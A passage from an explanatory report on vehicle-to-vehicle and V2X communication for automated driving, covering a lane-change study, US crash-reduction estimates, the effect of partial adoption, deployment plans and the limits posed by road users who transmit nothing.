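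| 15 per km, stopped vehicle in right lane | 55% | 85% |
| 25 per km, stopped vehicle in right lane | 47% | 79% |

The improvement is large, but the baseline is weak because it assumes constant speed and so can't predict any braking or lane change. A learned predictor would probably do better. The version with shared plans also took many more vehicles into account, so the study doesn't separate the value of knowing their intentions from the value of looking further ahead.

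The results concern motorways where every vehicle takes part, and they measure completed lane changes, not crashes. They provide little evidence about unprotected left turns in a city. Announced plans are well-informed forecasts, but they can still turn out wrong. Even with shared plans, 15% to 21% of attempted lane changes failed, mainly because traffic beyond 500 m changed and forced closer vehicles to change their plans.

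### Large estimates, slow deployment

In 2014, USDOT estimated that the two junction warnings could prevent up to 592,000 crashes and save 1,083 lives a year in the United States. That is about half of the crashes of the types they address, and the lives saved would equal about 9% of intersection deaths in 2022. NHTSA's V2V factsheet gives a range of 400,000 to 600,000 crashes and 780 to 1,080 lives if every vehicle in the country had the technology. NHTSA called its estimate "very preliminary" in its 2014 notice on a possible V2V requirement.

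The benefit falls steeply when only some vehicles have radios, because both vehicles in a conflict need one. If 30% of vehicles are equipped and meet at random, both have a radio in just 9% of encounters, and the same estimate shrinks to at most about 36,000 to 54,000 crashes a year. An autonomous vehicle with a radio could exchange messages with 30% of the cars it meets, but it would gain less from each warning than a distracted human driver does, because its sensors already monitor the road.

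USDOT's connected-vehicle efforts date to 1999, according to *Connected Vehicles* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. USDOT (2024) released a national plan for vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication, which also covers pedestrians and roadside equipment. Its targets for 2028 are modest. They include V2X at 25% of the junctions with signals in the 75 largest metropolitan areas and a commitment from two carmakers to build vehicles with the necessary radios, according to RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan*. Most new cars would still lack the radios if only two carmakers installed them.

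By September 2026, USDOT had a deployment programme at three sites, but full reports were still to come. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* describes a demonstration in poor visibility in which the system transmitted signal states, warned of possible red-light violations and detected vulnerable road users. The demonstration is encouraging for junctions in bad weather, but it doesn't show whether the system reduces crashes.

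### Road users who announce nothing

*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) notes that communication could remove prediction error if every vehicle took part, but calls this "often an ideal assumption". As long as many cars have no radio, the ego vehicle can infer little from the absence of a message. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a car is hidden in a side street, and 30% of cars transmit reliably. If no message arrives, the chance of a hidden car falls only to about 7%. Most pedestrians and cyclists carry no transmitter, and although a phone could send a person's position, it wouldn't show whether they were about to step off the kerb.

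Human-driven cars also have no planned path to transmit. Their radios can transmit braking or a turn signal, but this doesn't help when a driver turns without signalling, and drivers who run a red light by mistake won't announce it beforehand.

An ego vehicle that receives a message still has to compare it with what the sender is doing. If a car announces a right turn but is travelling at 40 mph just before the corner, its speed is better evidence of what it will do than its message.
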